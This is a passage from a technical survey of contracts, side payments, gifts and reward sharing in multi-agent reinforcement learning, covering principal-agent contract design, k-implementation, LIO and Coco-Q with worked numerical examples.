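The code from the Algorithmic Alignment Lab contains a second way to choose the contract, which the original paper did not use. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value function alongside each policy, to estimate how much reward the agent will get from a given state. After the first phase, the program can freeze these functions and read off what each agent expects under each contract. It then picks the contract with the highest total value among those that every agent would accept:

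maximise ΣVᵢ(θ) over θ, subject to Vᵢ(θ) ≥ Vᵢ(no contract) for every agent i.

This avoids the sparse, noisy training signal of the second phase, and every agent keeps its veto, at least according to the estimates. But it assumes part of the result, because a selfish proposer that can't charge for signing wouldn't necessarily pick the contract with the highest total reward. Experiments with this solver can show that a good contract exists and that agents know how to behave under it, but not that self-interested agents would arrive at it by themselves.

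The method also tends to pick contracts whose value it overestimates. Suppose 20 contracts are all worth exactly 10, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 11.9 on average, almost 2 more than the contract is worth. If playing without a contract is worth 11, the method will often select a contract that makes the agents worse off. Testing the few contracts with the highest estimates in new episodes would catch most of these mistakes.

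### Later work on contracts that agents propose themselves

There appear to be few follow-ups. The 2024 journal version by Haupt and colleagues still uses MOCA and tests it on the same kinds of problems: one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Independent replications are hard to find, and the public code has few users. The largest group in the original experiments had eight agents.

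*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) is perhaps the most closely related later training method. It cites both the contracting paper and the thesis, but its agents learn to commit to future actions instead of payments, so it doesn't test whether MOCA works beyond the original games.

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) tests learned proposals more directly. A Sender knows how strong a student is and writes a recommendation, and a Receiver decides whether to hire the student. The Sender simultaneously learns a recommendation strategy and a contract to propose, a number c between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the Receiver's reward it wants in return. The Receiver sees both the strategy and the contract before it decides. If it rejects the contract, it must make the hiring decision without a recommendation.

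With contracts, the Sender's average reward rose to 0.55 and the Receiver's fell to 0.02. This fits the prediction that a proposer takes nearly all the gains, though the rules here also favor the proposer, because a Receiver that rejects the contract also loses the advice. The contract mostly moves reward from one agent to the other. The paper suggests that the contract's benefit was small because the Receiver had little surplus to give up. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to demand reward in exchange for something the other needs, which is easier than learning a contract that gets two agents out of a social dilemma.

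In other recent work, an outside party chooses the contracts. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a designer looks for a good contract in Cleanup with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which contract to try next. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal learns what share of the proceeds to offer, and the agents accept or reject the offer.

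None of this work shows agents in a social dilemma learning which events a contract should refer to. MOCA's first phase would be hard to extend to this because random draws cover a large contract space thinly. If a contract has one number to set, with ten levels to distinguish, 10,000 episodes provide an average of 1,000 at each level, but with four such numbers there are 10,000 combinations and only one episode for each on average. Networks can generalise from similar contracts, so training doesn't need to cover every combination, but a contract that assigns its own payment to every event in a grid game would have far more than four numbers.

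Agents built on language models may be able to avoid this search, because they can draft terms in words or code and use what they have already learned about agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), such agents negotiate their own contracts in a game that combines bargaining with navigation.

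## What if an outside principal designs and pays for the contracts?

Agents that propose contracts to one another have to learn to negotiate as well as to play. An outside party, which economists call the principal, can spare them the negotiation by designing and paying for the contracts. The principal wants certain outcomes but takes no actions of its own, like a video platform that depends on creators for good videos. It often can't see what an agent does and usually can't fine the agent, and both limits affect what a contract costs.

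### Paying for results

Ivanov and colleagues take the hidden-action model from the economists Holmström (1979) and Grossman and Hart (1983). In this model, an agent chooses among actions with different costs, and the action determines the probability of each outcome. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so its contract b sets a payment b(o) for each outcome o. Payments cannot be negative, a constraint called limited liability. The agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, and the principal keeps the value of the outcome minus the payment.

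In an example that uses numbers from Ivanov and colleagues, the agent can make an effort at a cost of 0.8 or make no effort at no cost. Effort raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. Success is worth 14/9, about 1.56, to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. Without a contract, the agent makes no effort, and the principal's expected payoff is 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.16.

If the principal pays b for success, the agent expects 0.9b − 0.8 with effort and 0.1b without. The agent does at least as well with effort when 0.8b ≥ 0.8, so the smallest sufficient payment is 1. At b = 1 the agent is indifferent, and contract theorists usually assume it then does what the principal prefers. The principal now expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5.

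The agent also gains 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. It would gain nothing if the principal could either see its effort or fine it for failing.

| What the principal can do | Cheapest contract that produces effort | Principal's expected gain | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the action | pay 0.8 for effort | 0.6 | 0 |
| See only the outcome, and fine the agent | pay 0.9 for success, fine 0.1 for failure | 0.6 | 0 |
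| See only the outcome, without fines | pay 1 for success | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A proposer that can demand a signing payment would charge the agent 0.1, so it would always want the contract with the highest welfare. Limited liability forbids that charge, so the principal can end up preferring a contract with lower welfare. For example, if success were worth only 1.1, effort would still add 0.88 in expected value at a cost of 0.8. But the principal would get 0.09 by paying for effort and 0.11 by paying nothing, so it would pay nothing.

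### The linear program

With more actions and outcomes, the principal can find the cheapest payments by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each action a that it might want, it solves

minimise Σₒ P(o | a) b(o)

subject to Σₒ P(o | a) b(o) − c(a) ≥ Σₒ P(o | a′) b(o) − c(a′) for every other action a′, and b(o) ≥ 0 for every outcome o.

Here c(a) is the cost of action a. For each a, the principal minimises the expected payment, subject to constraints that make a at least as good for the agent as any other action. The principal then picks the action that leaves it with the most after payment. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) notes that if one of the actions is free, the agent also can't lose by accepting, because it could take the free action and keep whatever it is paid.

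Some actions cannot be induced by any contract. In the example, a medium effort that costs 0.5 and succeeds half the time would be one such action. The agent would prefer it to no effort only if success paid at least 1.25 more than failure, and to full effort only if success paid at most 0.75 more. No contract meets both conditions, so the linear program for medium effort has no solution, and the principal has to choose between full effort and none.

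A linear contract is simpler because it gives the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward. In the original example, a share of 9/14, about 64 per cent, amounts to the same payment of 1. With many outcomes, a fixed share can cost more than tailored payments, but the principal only has to learn one number. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to the theoretical optimum. The agent had already learned to choose between language models of different sizes for mathematics problems, and its behaviour was frozen throughout, as in the second phase of MOCA.

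### Contracts over many steps

Ivanov and colleagues extend the model to Markov games by letting the principal offer a new contract in every state. The agent sees the offer and acts, and the outcome determines both the payment and the probabilities of the next state.

The payment the principal must offer at each step depends on what the agent expects to gain later. Suppose that success at the task above leads to a second, identical task, worth 0.1 to the agent, while failure ends the game. The agent then has an extra reason to succeed at the first task, so the principal now needs to pay only 0.9 for that success.

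The algorithm of Ivanov and colleagues finds such payments by alternating between two steps:

1. The agent works out its best policy, given the contracts the principal currently plans to offer in later states. The policy includes a response to every contract it might see in the current state.
2. The principal works out its best contracts, given those responses.

In the two-task game, suppose the principal first plans to pay nothing. The agent then expects no profit from the second task and would do either task for 1, so the principal plans to pay 1 for each. In the next round, the agent expects a profit of 0.1 from the second task and would do the first for 0.9. The principal lowers the first payment to 0.9, and both payments stay the same in later rounds.

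Ivanov and colleagues prove that in a game whose steps run from 0 to T, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The first round settles the contracts in the final states, where there is no future to consider, and each later round settles at least one earlier step. The two-task game has T = 1 and takes two rounds.

A principal that could commit to a threat would do better than in this equilibrium. In a version of the game where the second task follows whether or not the first succeeds, the equilibrium has the principal paying 1 for each success. The principal expects to gain 1 in total and the agent 0.2. If the principal could commit to paying nothing in the second task after a failure in the first, the agent would work on the first task for 0.9 per success. The principal would then expect to gain about 1.06. Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04, which leaves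 out the occasional success without effort. But the combined gain would fall from 1.2 to about 1.16, because an agent that tried the first task and failed would have no reason to try the second. Learning agents make many mistakes, so the principal would often have to carry out the threat and reduce its own gain. Ivanov and colleagues therefore consider the subgame-perfect solution more practical.

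### When the rounds never settle

The T + 1 guarantee holds only if the game has a last step. Ivanov and colleagues give an endless game in which the algorithm cycles. The principal earns 1.5 whenever play moves between the game's two states. Trying to move costs the agent 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent doesn't try, play still moves with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

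At first the principal pays nothing and the agent never tries. The principal calculates that 1.25 would be enough to make the agent leave the first state, so it plans to offer that. But the agent now expects the offer every time it is in the first state, where it will collect the 1.25 one time in ten without trying. This makes being in the first state more valuable to the agent, so 1.25 is no longer enough to make it leave. The principal would now have to pay about 1.65, which is more than the move is worth, so it goes back to paying nothing. The agent's expectations fall, 1.25 looks sufficient again, and the cycle repeats.

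The trouble arises because the agent profits when the principal can't see its action. If the principal can see the action, it pays exactly what the agent loses by following the recommendation. The agent then gains nothing from later contracts, so plans for those contracts don't change which states it prefers. The algorithm then finds an equilibrium in a single round, even in an endless game, if the principal starts by paying nothing.

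### Why a small error can be expensive

When the game is too large to solve exactly, the principal and the agent both have to learn. Ivanov and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The principal learns which action to recommend, and the linear program finds the smallest payments that get the agent to take it. The program is unchanged except that the agent's estimated value for action a, excluding the immediate payment, replaces the cost term −c(a). The principal therefore needs access to the agent's value estimates during training.

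Those estimates are never exact, and the cheapest contract leaves no room for error because it makes the agent indifferent between the recommended action and some alternative. The one-step example shows what happens when the principal pays more or less than the correct amount of 1.

| Payment for success | What the agent does | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | no effort | 0.06 |
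| 1.00 | effort, though indifferent | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | effort | 0.49 |
| 1.10 | effort | 0.41 |

The principal loses almost nine tenths of its gain if it pays 1 per cent too little, but less than 2 per cent if it pays 1 per cent too much, so it should err on the generous side. Ivanov and colleagues call the extra payment nudging. If each value estimate can be wrong by up to E, a comparison of two actions can be wrong by up to 2E, so the principal requires the recommended action to look better by at least 2E. With E = 0.02, the payment in the example rises to 1.05, which costs the principal another 0.045 on average.

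This insurance costs more when the outcome is a weaker signal of effort. If effort raised the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6, the same margin would add 0.4 to the payment instead of 0.05.

Ivanov and colleagues did not use nudging in their first experiments. They generated three random games, each with 1,023 states and two actions in every state, and trained a principal on each. They then tested the principal's contracts on an agent that always responded perfectly. The principal came within about 2 per cent of the best possible reward, although it recommended the right action in only about 90 per cent of states. Most of its mistakes were probably in states that the game rarely reaches or where the choice hardly matters.

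A principal that knows the game perfectly can still misjudge an agent that has mistaken beliefs about it. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal and an agent that disagree about what actions lead to, so the principal has to infer the agent's beliefs. If the agent in the one-step example thinks effort succeeds with probability 0.7, it won't work for less than 1.33. A principal that finds this out still gains 0.2 by paying for effort, but one that offers 1, which would be the correct payment if the agent knew the game, gets no effort.

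### Several agents and k-implementation

With several agents, the principal must also consider which equilibrium they will reach. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, it could pay each agent 1 when both cooperate. Each agent then gets 0 from mutual cooperation, as much as from defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learners that start by choosing at random would drift towards it, as they do towards hare in Stag Hunt.

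The principal can prevent this by also promising slightly more than 1 to an agent that cooperates while the other defects. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if the other agent cooperates, and strictly better if the other agent defects. The additional promise costs the principal nothing, because both agents cooperate and it never has to pay.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, a paper they first presented in 2003, work out the price of such schemes in general. An outside party can see what the agents do and can promise them payments, but it can't fine them or forbid any action. It wants to leave the agents with no reasonable choice except the desired one, assuming only that they avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A scheme that does this while paying out at most k is a k-implementation.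 For a single target outcome z, the lowest possible k is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where Uᵢ is agent i's original reward, x is any action it could take, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in the target outcome. The principal has to pay each agent what it could gain by being the only one to depart. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is 1 + 1 = 2.

A principal can get agents to play an outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium without paying anything, as long as they believe it would pay what it promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of two agents that each choose a fast or a slow service. An agent alone on the fast service gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the fast service they get 3 each, and if both choose the slow one they get 2 each. The principal promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the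 second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now better for the first agent whatever the second does, and the slow one is better for the second whatever the first does. They therefore choose different services, and the principal owes neither payment. This is the same device as the promise of 20 in the game of Chicken, but this principal doesn't want to exploit it.

Under limited liability, the principal can only reward the agents, so it has to pay 2 every time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. By contrast, nobody pays the agents' own fine of 1.5 once both cooperate. Cooperation raises the agents' welfare before payment by 2, from −4 to −2, so a principal that values its own money as much as the agents' rewards breaks even. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this problem by having their principal weight a unit of welfare ten times as heavily as a unit of payment.

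### The Coin Game with a principal

Ivanov and colleagues combined these ideas in their 7 × 7 version of the Coin Game. The principal recommends an action to each agent at every step and pays agents that comply. The aim is k-implementation of the policies with the highest welfare, which means finding the smallest payments that make following the recommendations each agent's best policy, whatever the other agent does.

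Exact payments would have to depend on the other agent's whole policy, which is impractical for neural networks, so Ivanov and colleagues simplified the training. In each episode, an agent either followed all of the principal's recommendations or ignored them all and played as if there were no principal. Once the principal had learned its contracts, the researchers trained two new agents under them. The principal no longer had access to the agents' value estimates, so this tested whether its contracts work on agents it didn't train with.

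The new agents reached about the same welfare as agents trained to maximise their total reward, and the principal paid out just over 30 per cent of that welfare. Giving each agent a bonus equal to everything the other earned would align their interests completely, but the principal would then pay out 100 per cent. The agents followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states. Ivanov and colleagues also compared each agent's reward under its own policy with its reward under the recommended one, holding the other agent's policy fixed. The ratio stayed close to 1, so the agents found little to gain by deviating.

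The hand-coded payments inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues gave each agent a constant share of what the other earned, and led to lower welfare on the same budget. A constant share pays too much when the agents would have cooperated anyway and too little when they are tempted to defect.

The result is less secure than it looks, because it didn't carry over to what should have been an easier game, played on a 3 × 3 grid for 20 steps. There, the new agents fell short of the best welfare, and the learned contracts did no better than the constant share. The agents kept finding policies that earned 5 to 10 per cent more than the recommended ones. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the all-or-nothing shortcut was the cause. When they nudged the agents by raising the payments by 10 per cent of welfare, the agents reached the best welfare. Agents on a constant share with the same increase still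 didn't. The standard rules of the Coin Game create a stronger temptation to defect, so they would presumably require larger payments.

The Coin Game principal sees what both agents do. When actions are hidden, each additional agent makes contracts more expensive, because the principal can't tell from the outcome who did the work. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.9 if two agents both work, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does, and working costs each agent 0.3. Each agent's work adds 0.4 to the chance of success, so each must be paid 0.75 for success, or 1.5 in total. A single agent that did both jobs would need only 0.75. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) proposes a neural-network method for designing contracts with several agents whose actions are hidden. Its authors know of no earlier practical algorithm for this problem.

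### What does it cost to learn a contract?

Outside a simulator, a principal can rarely see an agent's value estimates, so it has to offer contracts and observe the results. It earns less whenever it offers a poor contract. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as regret, the difference between what the best contract would have earned over T episodes and what the principal's actual contracts earned. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

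| Can payment depend on the action itself? | Does the principal know the agent's costs? | Regret grows roughly like |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | √T |
| no | no | T^(2/3) |
| no | yes | √T |

Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the average loss per episode would be about 0.001 for √T and 0.01 for T^(2/3), ignoring constant factors, which may be large.

Hidden action makes learning slower because the right payment depends on what else the agent could do. To know that a payment of 1 is enough in the one-step example, the principal must know how often success happens without effort, and it can measure this only by letting the agent be idle for a while. The algorithm for unknown costs uses T^(2/3) rounds to try all the actions before it settles on a contract.

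A principal that knows the agent's costs can take a shortcut. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the principal learns after each round what the agent did, though payment can't depend on it, so it can search for the payment at which the agent starts to work. If it knows that this threshold lies between 0 and 2, it can find it to within 0.002 in ten trials by halving the range each time. If the threshold is 1 and the cost is 0.8, the principal can infer that effort raises the chance of success by 0.8, even though it has seen the agent idle in only a few rounds. Wu and colleagues extend the √T result to games with many steps and agents that plan ahead, as long as the principal knows the costs.

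For the one-step results, they assume that each action makes some event more likely than every alternative does. The medium effort above violates this assumption, since full effort makes success more likely and no effort makes failure more likely. They also assume that the agent already knows its environment and always gives its best response to the current offer. This is reasonable if each agent meets the principal only once. An agent that meets the same principal repeatedly might refuse a fair offer in the hope of a better one, which would ruin the search.

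### When both sides learn

Wu and colleagues leave the case of agents that improve over time to future work. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies this case theoretically, with a principal and agents that all learn while they interact in large state spaces.

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, the Sender and Receiver also learn together, but the payment goes the other way. The Receiver acts, and it pays the Sender, which can only advise. Besides the hiring game, the paper tests them on a 10 × 10 grid with apples and diamonds. The Receiver moves through the grid and values only apples. The Sender sees the whole grid and recommends moves. It can advise for free or ask for a share of the Receiver's reward, and if the Receiver refuses, it has to search alone. The table shows average rewards per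 episode for two kinds of Sender.

| What the Sender values | How much of the grid the Receiver sees | Free advice (Receiver, Sender) | Advice for a share (Receiver, Sender) | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only apples | about 10% | 53.7 and 53.7 | 6.3 and 78.5 | −20.8 |
| only apples | about 50% | 53.7 and 53.7 | 20.1 and 81.0 | 11.7 |
| apples and diamonds equally | about 10% | 33.2 and 49.5 | 5.5 and 69.3 | −20.8 |
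| apples and diamonds equally | about 50% | 46.6 and 32.2 | 20.8 and 56.7 | 11.7 |

The Sender again takes most of the gains, but the Receiver keeps more when it can see more for itself. Even a nearly blind Receiver does much better than it would alone, partly because the contract gives the Sender a share of the Receiver's reward. The Sender can take at most all of that reward, which would leave the Receiver with zero, whereas the Receiver would lose 20.8 searching alone. A Sender that could charge a fixed fee could push the Receiver's reward below zero.

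The contract also changes the advice. A Sender that values both objects equally leads a nearly blind Receiver to 53 apples and 45 diamonds per episode when advice is free, but to 59 apples and 23 diamonds when it can earn a share of the Receiver's reward. But the two agents' combined reward was lower with contracts in all twelve combinations of interests and visibility that the paper tests, though by less than 1 in two of them. Payments between the agents cancel out, so they must have collected less in total. A likely reason is that the Receiver sometimes refused an expensive offer and then had to search without advice.

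## How do contracts compare with gifts, reward sharing and commitments to actions?

A contract commits an agent to payments that depend on what happens, but leaves it free to choose its actions. A gift involves less commitment because the agent hands over reward without having promised it. Committing to actions is a stronger commitment than a contract because the agent gives up control of what it does.

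| Mechanism | What an agent commits to | When | Who must consent | Effect on the equilibria of a one-step game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract from a single proposer | payments that depend on what happens | before play | everyone | can remove the bad ones |
| Gift | nothing | during play | the giver | none |
| Learned incentive | nothing, though the giver keeps rewarding the same behaviour | during training | the giver | changes them while the rewards last |
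| Reward sharing | a fixed share of its future reward | before play | everyone | can remove the bad ones |
| Coco-Q side payment | a joint action and a calculated payment | in every state | the method assumes consent | a joint plan takes their place |
| Joint action commitment | an action | before acting | the agents it binds | makes agreed outcomes possible |
| Program | a whole strategy, which can depend on the other programs | before play | nobody else | adds good ones, keeps bad ones |
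| Mediator | letting a third party act for it | before play | the agent that delegates | adds good ones, keeps bad ones |

### Gifts that bind nobody

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each agent can give the other some amount g while it chooses its action. Whatever the other agent does, the giver ends up with g less than if it had given nothing, so neither agent gives and both still defect. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that in every one-step game, no agent gives anything in a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), and the pure equilibria are otherwise the same as in the original game.

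The 1.5 fine for defecting also transfers reward, but an agent can avoid it by cooperating, so the fine changes which action earns the agent more reward. A gift that the recipient gets regardless of its action doesn't change this.

Gifts can still influence which equilibrium agents learn when a game has several. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2021 in Stag Hunt, where two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that forages gets 1, and one that hunts alone takes a loss. They trained pairs of agents 1,024 times for each version of the game, with gifts of 10.

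| Version of Stag Hunt | Runs that ended in joint hunting, without gifts | Runs that ended in joint hunting, with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter gets −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter gets −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter gets −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Lone hunter gets −6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Lone hunter gets −6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was risky, although most runs still ended in foraging. The small decline in the safest version could be chance.

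Wang and colleagues suggest that a gift makes hunting less risky for the recipient. That can't explain the effect in their mathematical analysis of the one-step game, where a gift adds the same amount to the recipient's reward whether it hunts or forages. The reward an agent loses by giving is a more likely cause. Suppose a lone hunter gets −6 and each agent hunts three times out of four. Hunting is then worth 0 on average and foraging 1, so an agent that follows its reward gradient starts to hunt less.

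If the agent also gives 10 away in 40 per cent of rounds, its average reward, excluding gifts it receives, falls to −3.75. Hunting without a gift and foraging without one are then both much better than average. The gradient strengthens each action in proportion to how often the agent already takes it. Because the agent hunts three times as often as it forages, the gradient strengthens hunting without a gift more than foraging without one, and on balance the agent hunts slightly more. The deep Q-learning agents in the table learn differently, so the reason for their improvement is less clear.

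In longer games, agents can give gifts after seeing what others have done. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) let each of ten agents in Harvest split a gift of 1 among all the agents in front of it. The gift came either out of the giver's own reward or out of a separate budget that could be used only for gifts. With a budget, or with no gifts at all, the agents overharvested from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. When gifts came out of the giver's own reward, returns dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

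But the agents protected the apples by removing one another, not by learning to hold back. Lupu and Precup's version of Harvest includes a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, and all the groups eventually used it this way. The agents whose gifts were deducted from their own reward only began doing so earlier. All the groups ended up with the same average number of agents in play.

Researchers still compare other methods against gifts, as Christoffersen and colleagues do in their experiments. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) makes giving a separate yes-or-no decision, so an agent can give without using up a move. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) distinguishes gifts of reward from gifts of resources that the recipient needs for its task. The dominance argument covers only gifts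 of reward, because a resource can change what the recipient can do.

### Learning which rewards change another agent's behaviour

Without a contract, an agent can still reward another for cooperating, but this is hard to learn through ordinary reinforcement learning because the giver loses reward immediately, while the recipient may need many episodes to change its behaviour. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called LIO, in which the giver calculates how the rewards it gives affect the recipient's learning.

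Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which sets the rewards it gives for other agents' actions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the game and from one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to increase its total reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have increased its own reward from the game in that second episode.

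In Step 4, the giver must differentiate through the recipient's learning update. By the chain rule, the effect of an incentive on the giver's reward is the incentive's effect on the recipient's new policy multiplied by that policy's effect on the giver's reward. A LOLA agent also accounts for another agent's learning, but it influences that learning only through its own actions in the game.

Yang and colleagues work this out for the payoffs of the running Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the giver pays η_C when the recipient cooperates and η_D when it defects. Cooperating costs the recipient 1, so in a one-step game with learning rate α, its probability p of cooperating changes to

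p̂ = p + α(η_C − η_D − 1).

The giver gains 2 when the recipient cooperates, so a small increase in η_C raises the giver's reward from the game by 2α times that increase, and the same increase in η_D lowers it by as much. The giver keeps increasing η_C and decreasing η_D until η_C − η_D exceeds 1, after which the recipient learns to cooperate. If both agents use LIO, they converge to mutual cooperation.

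This proof assumes that giving costs the giver nothing. If the giver instead pays the full cost, raising η_C by a small amount costs it p times that amount, and the gradient becomes 2α − p. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the gradient is −0.3, so the giver reduces the incentive. Paying slightly more than 1 for cooperation worth 2 would benefit the giver in the long run, but the calculation includes the effect of only one learning step.

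Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. Weighting the penalty for giving incentives too heavily drove the incentives to zero before the agents could learn their effects. They set the weight to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. Their results therefore show that agents can learn which behaviour to reward, but not that they would give up some of their own reward to do so. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) does deduct gifts from the giver's own reward.

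The 2020 experiments also included Escape Room, a game in which one agent must take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Agents that could give reward as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but the results varied widely between runs. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. They also did this when they had to estimate each other's policies, though they learned more slowly and still needed to know each other's observations and rewards.

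In Cleanup, one of two LIO agents specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a centrally trained pair. Late in training, the collector also rewarded cleaning attempts that missed the waste. The cleaner rarely missed by then, so the collector had probably stopped distinguishing misses from hits. A contract that pays for each piece of waste removed can't start rewarding misses.

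LIO recipients can't refuse a reward, and a giver can exploit this. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and rewarded the other for cooperating. The agents' combined reward from the game itself was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Capping promises and making them in stages, as Geffner and colleagues propose, would give the other agent a chance to stop this.

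### Committing a share of future reward

A contract can also give each agent a stake in the others' success without specifying any actions. Willis and colleagues study agreements in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, whether positive or negative, and transfers the rest.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates then bears s of its own loss of 1 and receives 1 − s of the other's gain of 2. Cooperation is at least as good as defection if

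2(1 − s) − s ≥ 0, or s ≤ 2/3.

Each agent can therefore keep at most two thirds of its reward. At exactly two thirds, it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the agents should share slightly more than a third. If each keeps 60 per cent, an agent facing a cooperator gets −1 by cooperating and −1.2 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −1.8 by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

With more agents, the cost of cooperating stays the same, but each other agent may receive only a small part of the benefit. Willis and colleagues calculate how much of their reward agents can keep in different networks, both when they divide the shared part equally and when they choose whom to share it with. The table applies their formulas to ten agents with the costs and benefits of the running example.

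| Who affects whom | Share each agent can keep if it divides the rest equally | Share each agent can keep if it chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent affects all the others equally | 18% | 18% |
| Each agent affects one neighbour | 18% | 67% |
| Each agent affects near neighbours most | 18% | at least 33% |
| One central agent interacts with each of the others | 18% | 18% |

Choosing who receives shared reward helps when each agent depends mainly on a few others. In a ring where each agent benefits from one neighbour's cooperation, an agent needs to share reward only with that neighbour, however large the ring is. When all agents affect each other equally, the share of reward that each can keep falls towards zero as the group grows.

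For games with an irregular structure, Willis and colleagues find the shares by linear programming. Their program maximizes the smallest share that any agent keeps of its own reward, while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do. With n agents, this requires n2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions. Computing time roughly tripled with each additional agent and reached 86 seconds for 17 agents.

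Equal sharing is less suitable when agents should do different jobs. Willis and colleagues describe a three-agent game in which welfare is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. The agents can solve this by choosing roles first and setting unequal transfers, but then each keeps only 3/11 of its own reward. Cleanup has a similar problem because only some agents need to clean.

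Learning agents may still divide the work without such an agreement, which would explain why partial reward sharing worked so well in the SocialJax version of Cleanup. But the researchers imposed the sharing, so this result doesn't show that self-interested agents would agree to it.

An agent may refuse to share rewards if it expects to do well without an agreement. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, an agent that goes straight while the other swerves gets 4, and each gets 3 if both swerve. So an agent that is confident the other will swerve won't sign an agreement that makes both swerve.

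Reward sharing can also redistribute reward in ways that some agents dislike. In one example, mutual cooperation earns one agent 9 and the other 3, but the sharing rule that sustains cooperation leaves both with 6. The agents could restore the original split with a signing payment of 3 to the first agent, without affecting their incentives.

### Calculating side payments with Coco-Q

Under the single-proposer theorem, the proposer receives all the gains. Coco-Q (Sodomka, Hilliard, Littman and Greenwald, 2013) instead calculates how to divide them between two agents. It uses the "cooperative-competitive" or coco value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed for games where agents can make binding agreements and payments.

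Let A and B be the two agents' rewards for each joint action. Their coco values are

coco₁ = ½ max(A + B) + ½ val(A − B)

coco₂ = ½ max(A + B) − ½ val(A − B).

Each agent starts with half of the highest possible total, and the second term adjusts for bargaining strength. The quantity val(A − B) is the result of optimal play in a game where the agents stop cooperating, and one tries to make the difference between their rewards, A − B, as large as possible while the other tries to make it as small as possible.

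In the simplified Cleanup game, cleaning lowers one agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The highest total reward is 2, so each agent's coco value starts at half of that, which is 1. If they stop cooperating, the cleaner doesn't clean and neither agent has an advantage, so both coco values stay at 1. To reach these values when the cleaner cleans, the other agent transfers 2 of its reward to the cleaner.

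Suppose the other agent could also dump waste, which would lower its own payoff by 1 and the cleaner's by 3. If the two stopped cooperating, the other agent would dump and end up 2 ahead of the cleaner. This threat lowers the cleaner's coco value to 0 and raises the other agent's to 2. The payment for cleaning falls from 2 to 1, even though the other agent never dumps.

The result can leave an agent worse off than having no agreement. If dumping would lower the cleaner's payoff by 5, the cleaner's coco value would be −1, and it would have to clean without being paid. Without an agreement, the other agent has no reason to dump, because dumping lowers its own payoff by 1, so the cleaner would get 0 and would veto the arrangement if it could.

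Coco-Q extends this calculation to Markov games. It estimates a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each agent i, state s and joint action a, and moves the estimate towards

rᵢ + γcocoᵢ(s′),

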